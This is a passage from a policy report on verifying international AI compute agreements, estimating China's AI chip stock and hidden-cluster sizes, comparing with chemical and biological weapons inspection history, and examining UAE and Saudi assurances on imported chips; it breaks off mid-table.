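Outsiders can also estimate the compute available to China from supply, by adding legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, then subtracting retired chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates all of these except retirements, as of roughly the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer estimate of smuggling.

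| Term | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Retirements | Not estimated | – |

Using its own figure for smuggling, ChinaTalk estimates a total of 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range comes from adding up all the low ends and all the high ends of the four terms. If the terms' errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be extreme at once, and the range should be closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million. In a companion article, Nick Corvino worked backward from the compute that Chinese models need and reached nearly the same total, though with margins this wide,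 such close agreement must be partly luck.

**Legal imports** are the term we can estimate with the most confidence, because the sellers are public companies that report sales to China in their filings. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H20 chips, which amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate leaves out pending orders for the much faster H200.

**Domestic production** is mostly Huawei's. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's figures of 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C, which together make up 78% of the domestic total in H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, a total 5% higher than Epoch's. Alibaba's chip unit comes next, with 470,000 much weaker chips. ChinaTalk cautions that Chinese chips may perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest.

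To have secretly made far more AI chips, Chinese factories would have needed a hidden supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI identifies this memory as Huawei's main constraint and estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much of it to use in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA this year.

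**Capacity rented abroad** is the largest term. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. ChinaTalk suggests that long-distance delays would keep Chinese companies from using this capacity for large training runs. Those delays are a good reason not to spread one run over several countries, but they wouldn't prevent a run at a single site in Johor, because the chips need fast links to each other, not to the engineers.

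Chip retirements probably matter little so far, because most of the stock is new. Before the October 2023 controls, China legally imported chips equivalent to about 218,000 H100s. Scrapping all of them would reduce the stock inside China by about a tenth.

#### Smuggled chips

One of Epoch AI's two estimates of chip smuggling into China adds up public allegations of chips diverted on their way to legitimate buyers, which come to 282,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, and press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it imported. Neither case is proven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

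Epoch AI's median guess is that 25% of smuggling comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, about 350,000 H100-equivalents would have been smuggled at an 80% detection rate, and 2.8 million at 10%. After discounting for false and exaggerated allegations, Epoch AI gets a median of 530,000.

The other method starts from the Chinese gray market, where reporters have found dozens of vendors. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by their yearly sales (204 to 12,000 chips each). The geometric mean of each range gives about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year. After allowing for faster chips and for sales that bypass the market, Epoch AI reaches a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

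As another check, Epoch AI's customs data on imports suggest that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. Sales records, which leave out smuggled chips, give 5.5%. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises the sales figure to about 9%, so the two sources roughly agree, although they don't cover exactly the same period.

#### The world total

Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide figures of 20.2 million chips made and 15.7 million traced to an owner also come from the sales records. They call the units chips, but they must mean H100-equivalents, because their figure for China is 1.12 million and Chinese companies bought more H20s than that. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a press report with a similar figure from Epoch AI of 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies held at the end of 2025.

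Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't locate it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover where chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI's database of data centers gives locations but probably covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

The 20.2 million figure is also out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the world total has probably doubled since the end of 2025. A 1% error in the total, about 200,000 H100-equivalents at that time, would now be about 400,000. Unless the estimates become more precise, their error could hide larger and larger clusters.

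### The largest undeclared cluster

We can leave out the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad when looking for a hidden cluster in China, because the host countries would have to declare it. The other terms, including Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling, add up to about 2.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If their errors are independent, the range is roughly 1.5 to 3.0 million. The official computing-power total for that December was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. If China had declared that amount, outsiders could conclude only that the undeclared remainder was between zero and 1.4 million.

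The chip balance can't exclude even a very large hidden cluster. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 15% of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. To rule it out, analysts would have to know the total stock in China to within 5%, but current estimates could be 25% too high or 50% too low.

Satellite imagery narrows the range much more. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 80 MW of IT power with the chips used at Abilene, or about 210 MW with those used at Horinger, plus enough cooling equipment for that load. A reasonable range for the largest single undeclared cluster in China is therefore 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Several hundred thousand seems very unlikely, although nobody has publicly tested how well satellites find large sites that a state is trying to hide.

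The total across several hidden sites could be larger. Ten clusters of 30,000 would hold 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would easily fit within the error of the chip balance. As developers get better at spreading one training run over many sites, the total may matter more than the size of the largest site.

### Training runs and treaty thresholds

Whether a cluster of this size is dangerous depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would ban those above 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) both set the limit at 10²⁷. Outside estimates suggest that training xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

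The table shows how long each run would take at 40% of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training. With 16-bit numbers, the times would double.

| Training run | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit in the draft treaty) | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (limit in Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 15 days | 35 hours |
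| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 2 years | 73 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (limit in Miotti and colleagues, and in Aguirre) | 4 years | 146 days |

Under the draft treaty, even the smaller cluster could complete a forbidden run over a weekend. It would need four years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and someone might find it before then. The larger cluster could exceed any of the four limits within five months.

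Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a cluster. Miotti and colleagues would forbid more than 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is about 5,000 H100s at 8 bits or 10,000 at 16 bits. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher. These caps fall close to the two ends of the range in which a hidden cluster might exist, so outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing a violation of Aguirre's cap but a much poorer chance of noticing a violation of the lower one. The draft treaty would require monitoring from 16 H100s upward, and clusters that small are far too small for satellites to detect.

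A hidden cluster also becomes more valuable as the limits on everyone else become stricter. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. A hidden site the size of Horinger could not keep up with the leading American developers today. But if they all limited their training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, it could train the most powerful new model in the world.

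### Does state direction make the total uncertain?

Smuggling has the widest range in the chip balance. In Epoch AI's estimate, the high end is 1.3 million H100-equivalents above the low end and more than five times as large. The range for rented capacity, which ChinaTalk considers the greatest uncertainty, is nearly as wide, at 1.2 million, but its high end is only three times its low end. Smuggling matters most for a hidden cluster inside China.

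State direction of the economy explains little about why chip smugglers hide or why vendors in China can advertise the chips. Smugglers hide from American export officials, and many of the companies involved are private firms outside China. Vendors can advertise in China because selling the chips is legal there. Because the sales are legal, the Chinese government also has little reason to track them and may not know where the chips are.

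Commercial secrecy, much of it by American companies, makes it uncertain how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Epoch AI is also less confident about its figures for Amazon than for any other chip maker.

China's official records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

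The same percentage error would miss more compute in the United States than in China, because 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. One percent of the American share at the end of 2025 was about 145,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest cluster that China could plausibly hide. But American chips are easier to trace to an owner, because a few large listed companies hold most of them.

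State direction matters more for domestic production. ChinaTalk could estimate that production fairly closely because Chinese chip makers report their sales, and several plan to go public and will have to publish more. The government could stop much of this disclosure, or have a factory supply the army without any public sale. If the published figures missed a tenth of production through 2025, the missing chips would amount to 90,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for a hidden cluster at the top of the range. Epoch AI expects China's memory production to grow quickly by 2028, so a rising share of Chinese compute may come from factories whose output the state can keep secret.

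## How did chemical weapons declarations work in state-led industries?

Governments have been declaring civilian factories to foreign inspectors since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients also go into plastics, inks and pesticides, so its 193 member states have to declare ordinary chemical plants too. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects the declarations and sends inspectors. Members include Russia and China, whose chemical industry is the world's largest and partly state-owned.

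Inspectors now routinely check declared plants, in China as elsewhere. The serious deceptions involved programs that states did not declare, and outsiders learned about those mostly from defectors, poisonings and, in Syria, the fall of the government.

### What a state declares

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry uses them. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons ingredients. A country must declare any plant that produces more than a set amount in a year, and inspectors may visit plants that exceed a second, usually higher, amount.

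| Category | Typical contents | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Facilities open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents such as sarin | 100 grams for most laboratories | Same | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients with limited civilian use | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Industrial chemicals such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
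| Other plants | Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

The facility and inspection counts come from the OPCW's (2025) report on 2024. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the lower limit for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine, because nerve agents contain some of these elements. India's National Authority lists the inspection thresholds.

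Each member has a national authority, the government office that gathers reports from plants and receives inspectors. Britain's collects information from companies, universities and government bodies, and sends the OPCW a declaration of the past year's activity within 90 days of the year's end, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before the start of the year they cover. China's authority is part of MIIT, the ministry that also publishes the national computing-power total.

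The state has to declare a plant regardless of who owns it, so a state-owned refinery and a private dye maker fill in the same forms. For former weapons factories, the treaty text in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* requires the name of every owner and operating company since 1946. A ministry can't remove a plant from the list by transferring it to a new company.

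### How an inspection works

OPCW staff choose which plants to inspect. Inspectors first visit a Schedule 2 plant above the inspection threshold within a year of its declaration, and how often they return depends on the perceived risk. Staff select Schedule 3 and fourth-category plants at random, with weighting intended partly to spread inspections across countries. The national authority gets at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for the other two categories.

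At the plant, inspectors hear a briefing, tour the site, compare records with the declaration and sometimes take samples. Managed access lets the host protect secrets while showing that it complies. For example, staff can cover equipment or put away papers unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors can also set their analytical instruments to report only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, which shows whether a banned agent is present without revealing the recipe for a company's new pesticide.

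Routine visits go only to declared plants. For everything else the treaty provides the challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory, declared or not:

1. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the request, which takes three-quarters of its 41 members. If 31 governments don't vote to stop it, it goes ahead.
2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country.
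3. The host has to bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. They can then check vehicles that leave.
4. The host has to let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival, under managed access. They can stay for 84 hours.

The host therefore can't lawfully refuse outright, but it can negotiate over what inspectors see. It may also take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it complies.

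### The record at declared plants

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 during the pandemic and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. In its March 2026 *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain called for a return to 241.

In 200 inspections in 2024, inspectors found no evidence of a weapons program and recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's label for unresolved doubts about compliance. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108, inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. At three sites, they found a plant that was on the inspection list only because of a declaration error.

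That doesn't show there were no such programs. At 137 inspections a year, visiting every plant in the fourth category once would take 32 years. Inspectors who visit declared plants also have little chance of finding an undeclared one, so the results are much stronger evidence that declarations are correct than that they are complete.

Trade reports partly check whether declarations are complete, because the exporting and importing countries both declare shipments. In 2023, the two countries' declarations didn't match for 567 (70%) of the 807 large transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members. China's government attributes such mismatches to differences in how countries collect trade data, and says OPCW meetings have repeatedly reached the same conclusion (People's Republic of China, 2023). This probably explains most mismatches, but a smuggled shipment would be hard to notice among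 more than 500 innocent ones.

#### China's plants

China has more declared plants than any other member. Its report *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)* lists 1,425, about a quarter of the world total at the time. China Daily reports that China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. Many of the others concerned weapons that Japanese forces abandoned there during the Second World War. For comparison, an undated chart from India's National Authority shows about 600 plants in the fourth category.

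In its position paper, China claims that all the inspection reports demonstrate its faithful compliance. China is not a neutral judge of its own compliance, but the figures show that a state with strict secrecy laws can let foreign inspectors into hundreds of factories. Central and local officials take part in each visit. The OPCW doesn't break down its published results by type of owner, so they can't show whether state-owned plants make more errors than private ones.

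The treaty's inspection limits also favor large producers. For Schedule 3 and the fourth category together, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared plants, and never more than 20. China has declared 1,387 such plants, so without the ceiling of 20 it could receive up to 72 inspections a year. In 2016 it received 20. At that rate, inspecting every plant once would take 69 years. A country with 20 plants could receive four inspections a year, enough to cover all of them in five years.

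According to the position paper, states most often make mistakes in declaring a plant's main activities, its capacity for Schedule 2 chemicals, the product codes and the number of production plants on a site. Companies also struggle to tell which chemicals the rules cover. In response, China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals, which its officials cross-checked with OPCW staff and published in 2019. The catalogue improved the state's knowledge of its own industry, but it came more than 20 years after the treaty took effect. At a meeting in May 2025, the Chinese ministries responsible for compliance were still calling for better coordination between departments and provinces, according to GMT8 Press' *Inter-Ministerial Joint Meeting on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

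### Novichok

From the early 1970s, Soviet chemists at a state research institute developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichoks. One aim was to make them from ingredients that resembled those used in ordinary pesticides or fertilizers and that no treaty would list. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the institute, revealed the program in a Moscow newspaper in 1992. The authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994.

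Russia joined the Convention in 1997 and declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest stockpile of any country. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of this declared stockpile. Six months later, somebody used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain holds Russian military intelligence responsible. Russia denies this and says it never had a program by that name.

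Russia declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed them. If Western governments are right, it left a much smaller program off its declaration, and two decades of inspections at the declared sites did not expose it. A factory making tonnes of Novichok ingredients would probably exceed the threshold for declaring phosphorus compounds, but a laboratory making enough for an assassination falls far below any industrial threshold. The treaty still requires states to declare chemical weapons in any quantity.

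The treaty's lists were also out of date. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, a year after the Salisbury attack and 27 years after Mirzayanov's article. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) describes this as the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs that is not on any of the schedules. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says that using any toxic chemical to kill people is banned, whether or not the chemical is listed. The ban therefore covers more than routine industry declarations, which depend on the lists.

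### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. International teams destroyed all of the chemicals, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the facilities.

OPCW specialists compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and raised their doubts with the Syrian government. By the end of 2024, Syria had amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities, six chemical warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions. It had resolved only seven of the 26 issues that the specialists raised.

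After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors could see how much its declaration had left out. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors visited several of the undeclared locations and found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets. The new government corrected the declaration in June, adding another production facility and two storage sites, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August it destroyed 42 bombs under OPCW supervision. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* describes them as unfilled. Inspectors found more suspected equipment in early November, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

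The declaration was incomplete for two reasons. Assad's government knew what it had and concealed it. The new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents but doesn't know everything it inherited, partly because its predecessors hid or destroyed records. Access to sites, papers and former staff allowed inspectors to distinguish these two situations, which they couldn't have done from the declaration alone.

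Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the government to safeguard them. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors found some components there that may have come from the cylinders.

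### The inspections nobody requested

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997, even though Syria and Russia seem obvious candidates. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help in identifying the poison. The Trench's *OPCW* reports that 45 countries put formal questions to Russia after Navalny was poisoned in 2020, and that 55 signed a joint statement at the OPCW's 2021 conference. For Syria, OPCW members relied instead on special decisions and a UN resolution.

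Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. To name a site, they may have to reveal how they learned about it. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government moved the material, that government can claim to be innocent. It may also respond with a challenge of its own. The OPCW's staff have no power to start a challenge inspection themselves. In March 2026 the director-general said that he likewise had to wait for members to act on allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan.

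An unused inspection right may still deter some cheating, since a government can't be certain that nobody will ever use it. But this effect is impossible to measure, and it must shrink each year that a strong suspicion leads to no inspection request.

### Biopreparat

The clearest case of a fused civilian and military industry comes from biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but created no inspectorate. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for making medicines and vaccines. It did make some, but it also became a main part of the largest biological weapons program in history.

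Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at dozens of sites, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy director who moved to the United States in 1992. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had a civilian name and made civilian products, but by his account it could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in wartime. The army funded the work and set its requirements, a civilian agency provided the cover, and many employees knew only their own part.

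From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention voluntarily exchanged yearly declarations of their high-security laboratories and related activities, without inspections. The Soviet Union concealed its biological weapons program in its declarations. Western governments had long suspected the program existed, especially after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet Union blamed tainted meat. The turning point came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

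American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts restricted what they could see, but the experts still noticed equipment that made little sense for medicine, including a chamber for testing explosions. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons program in 1992. Russia then agreed to further visits, but these broke down within a few years, and it never opened its military biological laboratories to visitors.

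Biopreparat supports much of the pessimists' argument. The Soviet Union hid weapons work inside a civilian organization, made the official records match that cover, and filed declarations that outsiders couldn't test. But there were no inspectors, so the case can't show that inspections would have failed. The 1991 visits suggest that inspectors would have found something, at least in buildings full of specialized equipment, though they would have less to notice in a server hall.

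### American limits on inspections

Congress also restricted chemical inspectors in the 1998 law that put the Convention into effect in the United States. The law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the treaty does not contain. It forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the country, and it requires officials to get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry. The United States filed its industry declarations in 2000, about three years late.

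No president is known to have used the power to refuse an inspection, and OPCW inspectors regularly visit American plants. But the law gives other states a precedent. If China wrote the same exception into an agreement on compute, American negotiators would find it awkward to object.

The United States went further on biological weapons, rejecting a draft agreement in 2001 to add declarations and visits to the treaty. It argued that visits would endanger biodefense work and trade secrets without catching cheats. Russia had complained on similar grounds about visits to its laboratories in the 1990s, and some American companies disliked receiving Russian visitors.

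A declaration regime can work even if it allows some secrecy. One of the eight countries that declared a chemical weapons stockpile insisted that the OPCW keep its name confidential, and the OPCW still calls it "a State Party" in its reports. Inspectors nevertheless verified that the country, widely understood to be South Korea, destroyed its weapons.

### Chemicals and chips

Chemical plants are well suited to inspection because they stay in place and their work leaves traces. In Syria, inspectors sampled buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. At the base near Aleppo, they could still take eight samples from emptied storage tanks.

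An empty server hall offers nothing similar. Inspectors could tell from the cables and cooling equipment how much power the hall once used, but not which chips it held or what they computed. If the chips are still in place, the operator's logs may show past work, but the operator can delete or forge them. A finished model fits on a few drives that someone can carry out in a bag.

Chips are also easier to move than a reactor. Suppose a challenge inspection under the chemical rules targeted the 500 hidden servers in Hall 2. Inspectors would reach the gate within 48 hours with the shortest notice. A crew removing 50 servers a day could take out 100 before then, but would have to drive the other 400 past the inspectors. The same crew could remove a whole cluster of 100 servers or fewer before the inspectors arrived.

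In other ways chips are the easier case:

- **Identity.** One liter of a solvent looks like another, so chemical inspectors have to estimate quantities. Chips come in whole numbers and can carry serial numbers.
- **Origin.** Thousands of plants around the world can make chemical ingredients, whereas only a few factories make leading AI chips.
- **Number of sites.** The OPCW covers more than 5,000 inspectable plants with about 100 inspectors. A body that managed 200 inspections a year could visit all 52 of the large Chinese AI sites on MIIT's count annually with about a quarter of its capacity.
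- **Amounts that matter.** A few grams of nerve agent can kill, but a training run near the frontier needs thousands of chips and megawatts of power.

The missile treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 may be a closer model for movable objects. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left through the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Americans didn't need to see inside the Votkinsk factory, which was state-owned, secret and military, but both sides had to know where the factories were.

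### The Uppsala proposal

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a new AI organization modeled on the OPCW. The proposal came out of a two-day event at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, where about 60 arms control specialists and students worked with a database of past treaties. The paper leaves aside whether a treaty to create one is politically achievable.

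They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Treaties between two countries almost always have the parties inspect each other, while those with many members use an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. Such institutions also rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. The proposal therefore has three layers:

1. A global network continuously monitors power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, along with data that operators volunteer.
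2. Inspectors visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the network finds an anomaly or a member asks.
3. Some anomalies trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

The third layer responds to the worst weakness in the chemical regime, which is that nobody has used its challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that such inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful patron. The chemical record is worse, since nobody has challenged countries without patrons either.

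An automatic trigger depends on accurate data, and in China most of the data would come from state-owned companies. The trigger would miss a cluster that the grid company had recorded as a chemical plant. It would also miss the army institute in Hall 2, because the institute's chips and power are both declared. It would work best against anyone hiding from both the state and inspectors, such as a company with smuggled chips and a large electricity bill.

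Another difficulty is deciding how high to set the triggers for inspection. If each of the 100 unexplained electricity customers in the earlier example triggered one, a single country would need half as many inspections as the OPCW conducts worldwide in a year. Higher triggers would save inspectors' time but miss more small clusters. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave this decision to later work, which is reasonable for the output of a two-day event, but most of the proposal's value depends on where the triggers are set.

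They see three limits to the analogy: AI inspectors would be expensive to hire, AI changes much faster than chemical weapons, and AI hardware has both civilian and dangerous uses, whereas sarin has no civilian use. The contrast with sarin is overstated, because most OPCW inspections are of plants that make ordinary commercial products. The difference is that nobody can test what a chip computed last month the way a chemical inspector can test for a banned substance.

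The proposal also leaves open what happens when a host refuses an inspection. An automatic trigger would spare governments from accusing China or the United States of cheating. But if either country's army kept the inspectors out, the members would have to decide whether to treat the refusal as a violation. Many of those members would be the same governments that have never requested a challenge inspection in The Hague.

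## What do Gulf governments' assurances about imported chips prove?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia depend on American companies for advanced AI chips and need the US government's approval to buy them. In return, they have promised the US government that they will guard the chips, report on them and keep them out of Chinese hands. They have never declared their compute to an international body like the OPCW.

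These assurances can give American officials good evidence that a particular shipment reached an approved company. They are much weaker evidence of either country's total compute, and other governments see very little of the information behind them.

### Who owns the chips and the sites

The UAE's main AI company is G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. He also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns the AI company Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

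A very small group therefore controls the compute, the money behind it and much of the state. Officials in Abu Dhabi could probably make a few phone calls and find out how many AI chips the country has, whereas China's ministry has to monitor more than 1,000 facilities. But few of the people involved have an independent reason to contradict a false total.

| Site | Who is behind it | Status in late 2026 | Planned capacity |
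|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | G42 and American partners | Only the first phase has begun | 5 GW |
| Stargate UAE (the campus's first phase) | G42, with OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank | First 200 MW due in 2026 | 1 GW |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | Humain and DataVolt | 100 MW under construction | 1.5 GW |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | Humain | Out to tender | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW |

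The Saudi rows come mostly from the trade press. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) gives the size of the Oxagon campus, and its *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) describes a contract worth about $1 billion. DataVolt, a developer, will own and operate Oxagon, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take half of the first 100 MW. A Saudi declaration would need to name Humain, DataVolt and Nebius for one building.

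It is hard to say how much of the planned capacity is running. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that Stargate UAE's first 200 MW was almost finished in October 2026. That same month, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called its progress unclear. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that Oxagon will open in phases from late 2027. Humain nevertheless aims to have 1.7 GW in 2027.

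War has also given both states a good reason to disclose less. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate site, whose location had not been public. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread the rest of the 5 GW over many sites and build some of them underground. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. Dispersed and underground sites would be much harder to measure by satellite than one large campus in flat desert.

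### What the two states promised

The first arrangement was partly private. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. After consulting both governments, the companies also signed a contract on security, customer checks and export rules, which they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Smith told reporters that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. The companies announced the agreement but do not seem to have published its full text.

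Agreements between governments followed in 2025. In May, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a framework under which G42 would lead a consortium with American partners to build the campus. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. In November, Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI, and the United States allowed G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

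In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, gave the UAE a status that Saudi Arabia lacks. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the buyers that can now receive advanced AI chips without a license:

- **Government agencies**, including the armed forces. State-owned corporations and government contractors don't qualify.
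- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42**, until 6 April 2027. After that, they must apply for approval again unless they have become American companies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define what that means.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license, though BIS intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects some press reports that implied the whole country had become license-free.

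The Emirati armed forces can import AI chips without a license or a published ceiling, and their approval has no expiry date. Because G42 is also approved, a G42 hall could switch from a commercial customer to a military one without new approval. American officials may not mind, since the UAE is a defense partner. But for a declaration under an AI agreement, this would be the same hidden-tenant problem as in China.

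Outsiders can read the rule but not most of the terms around it:

| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
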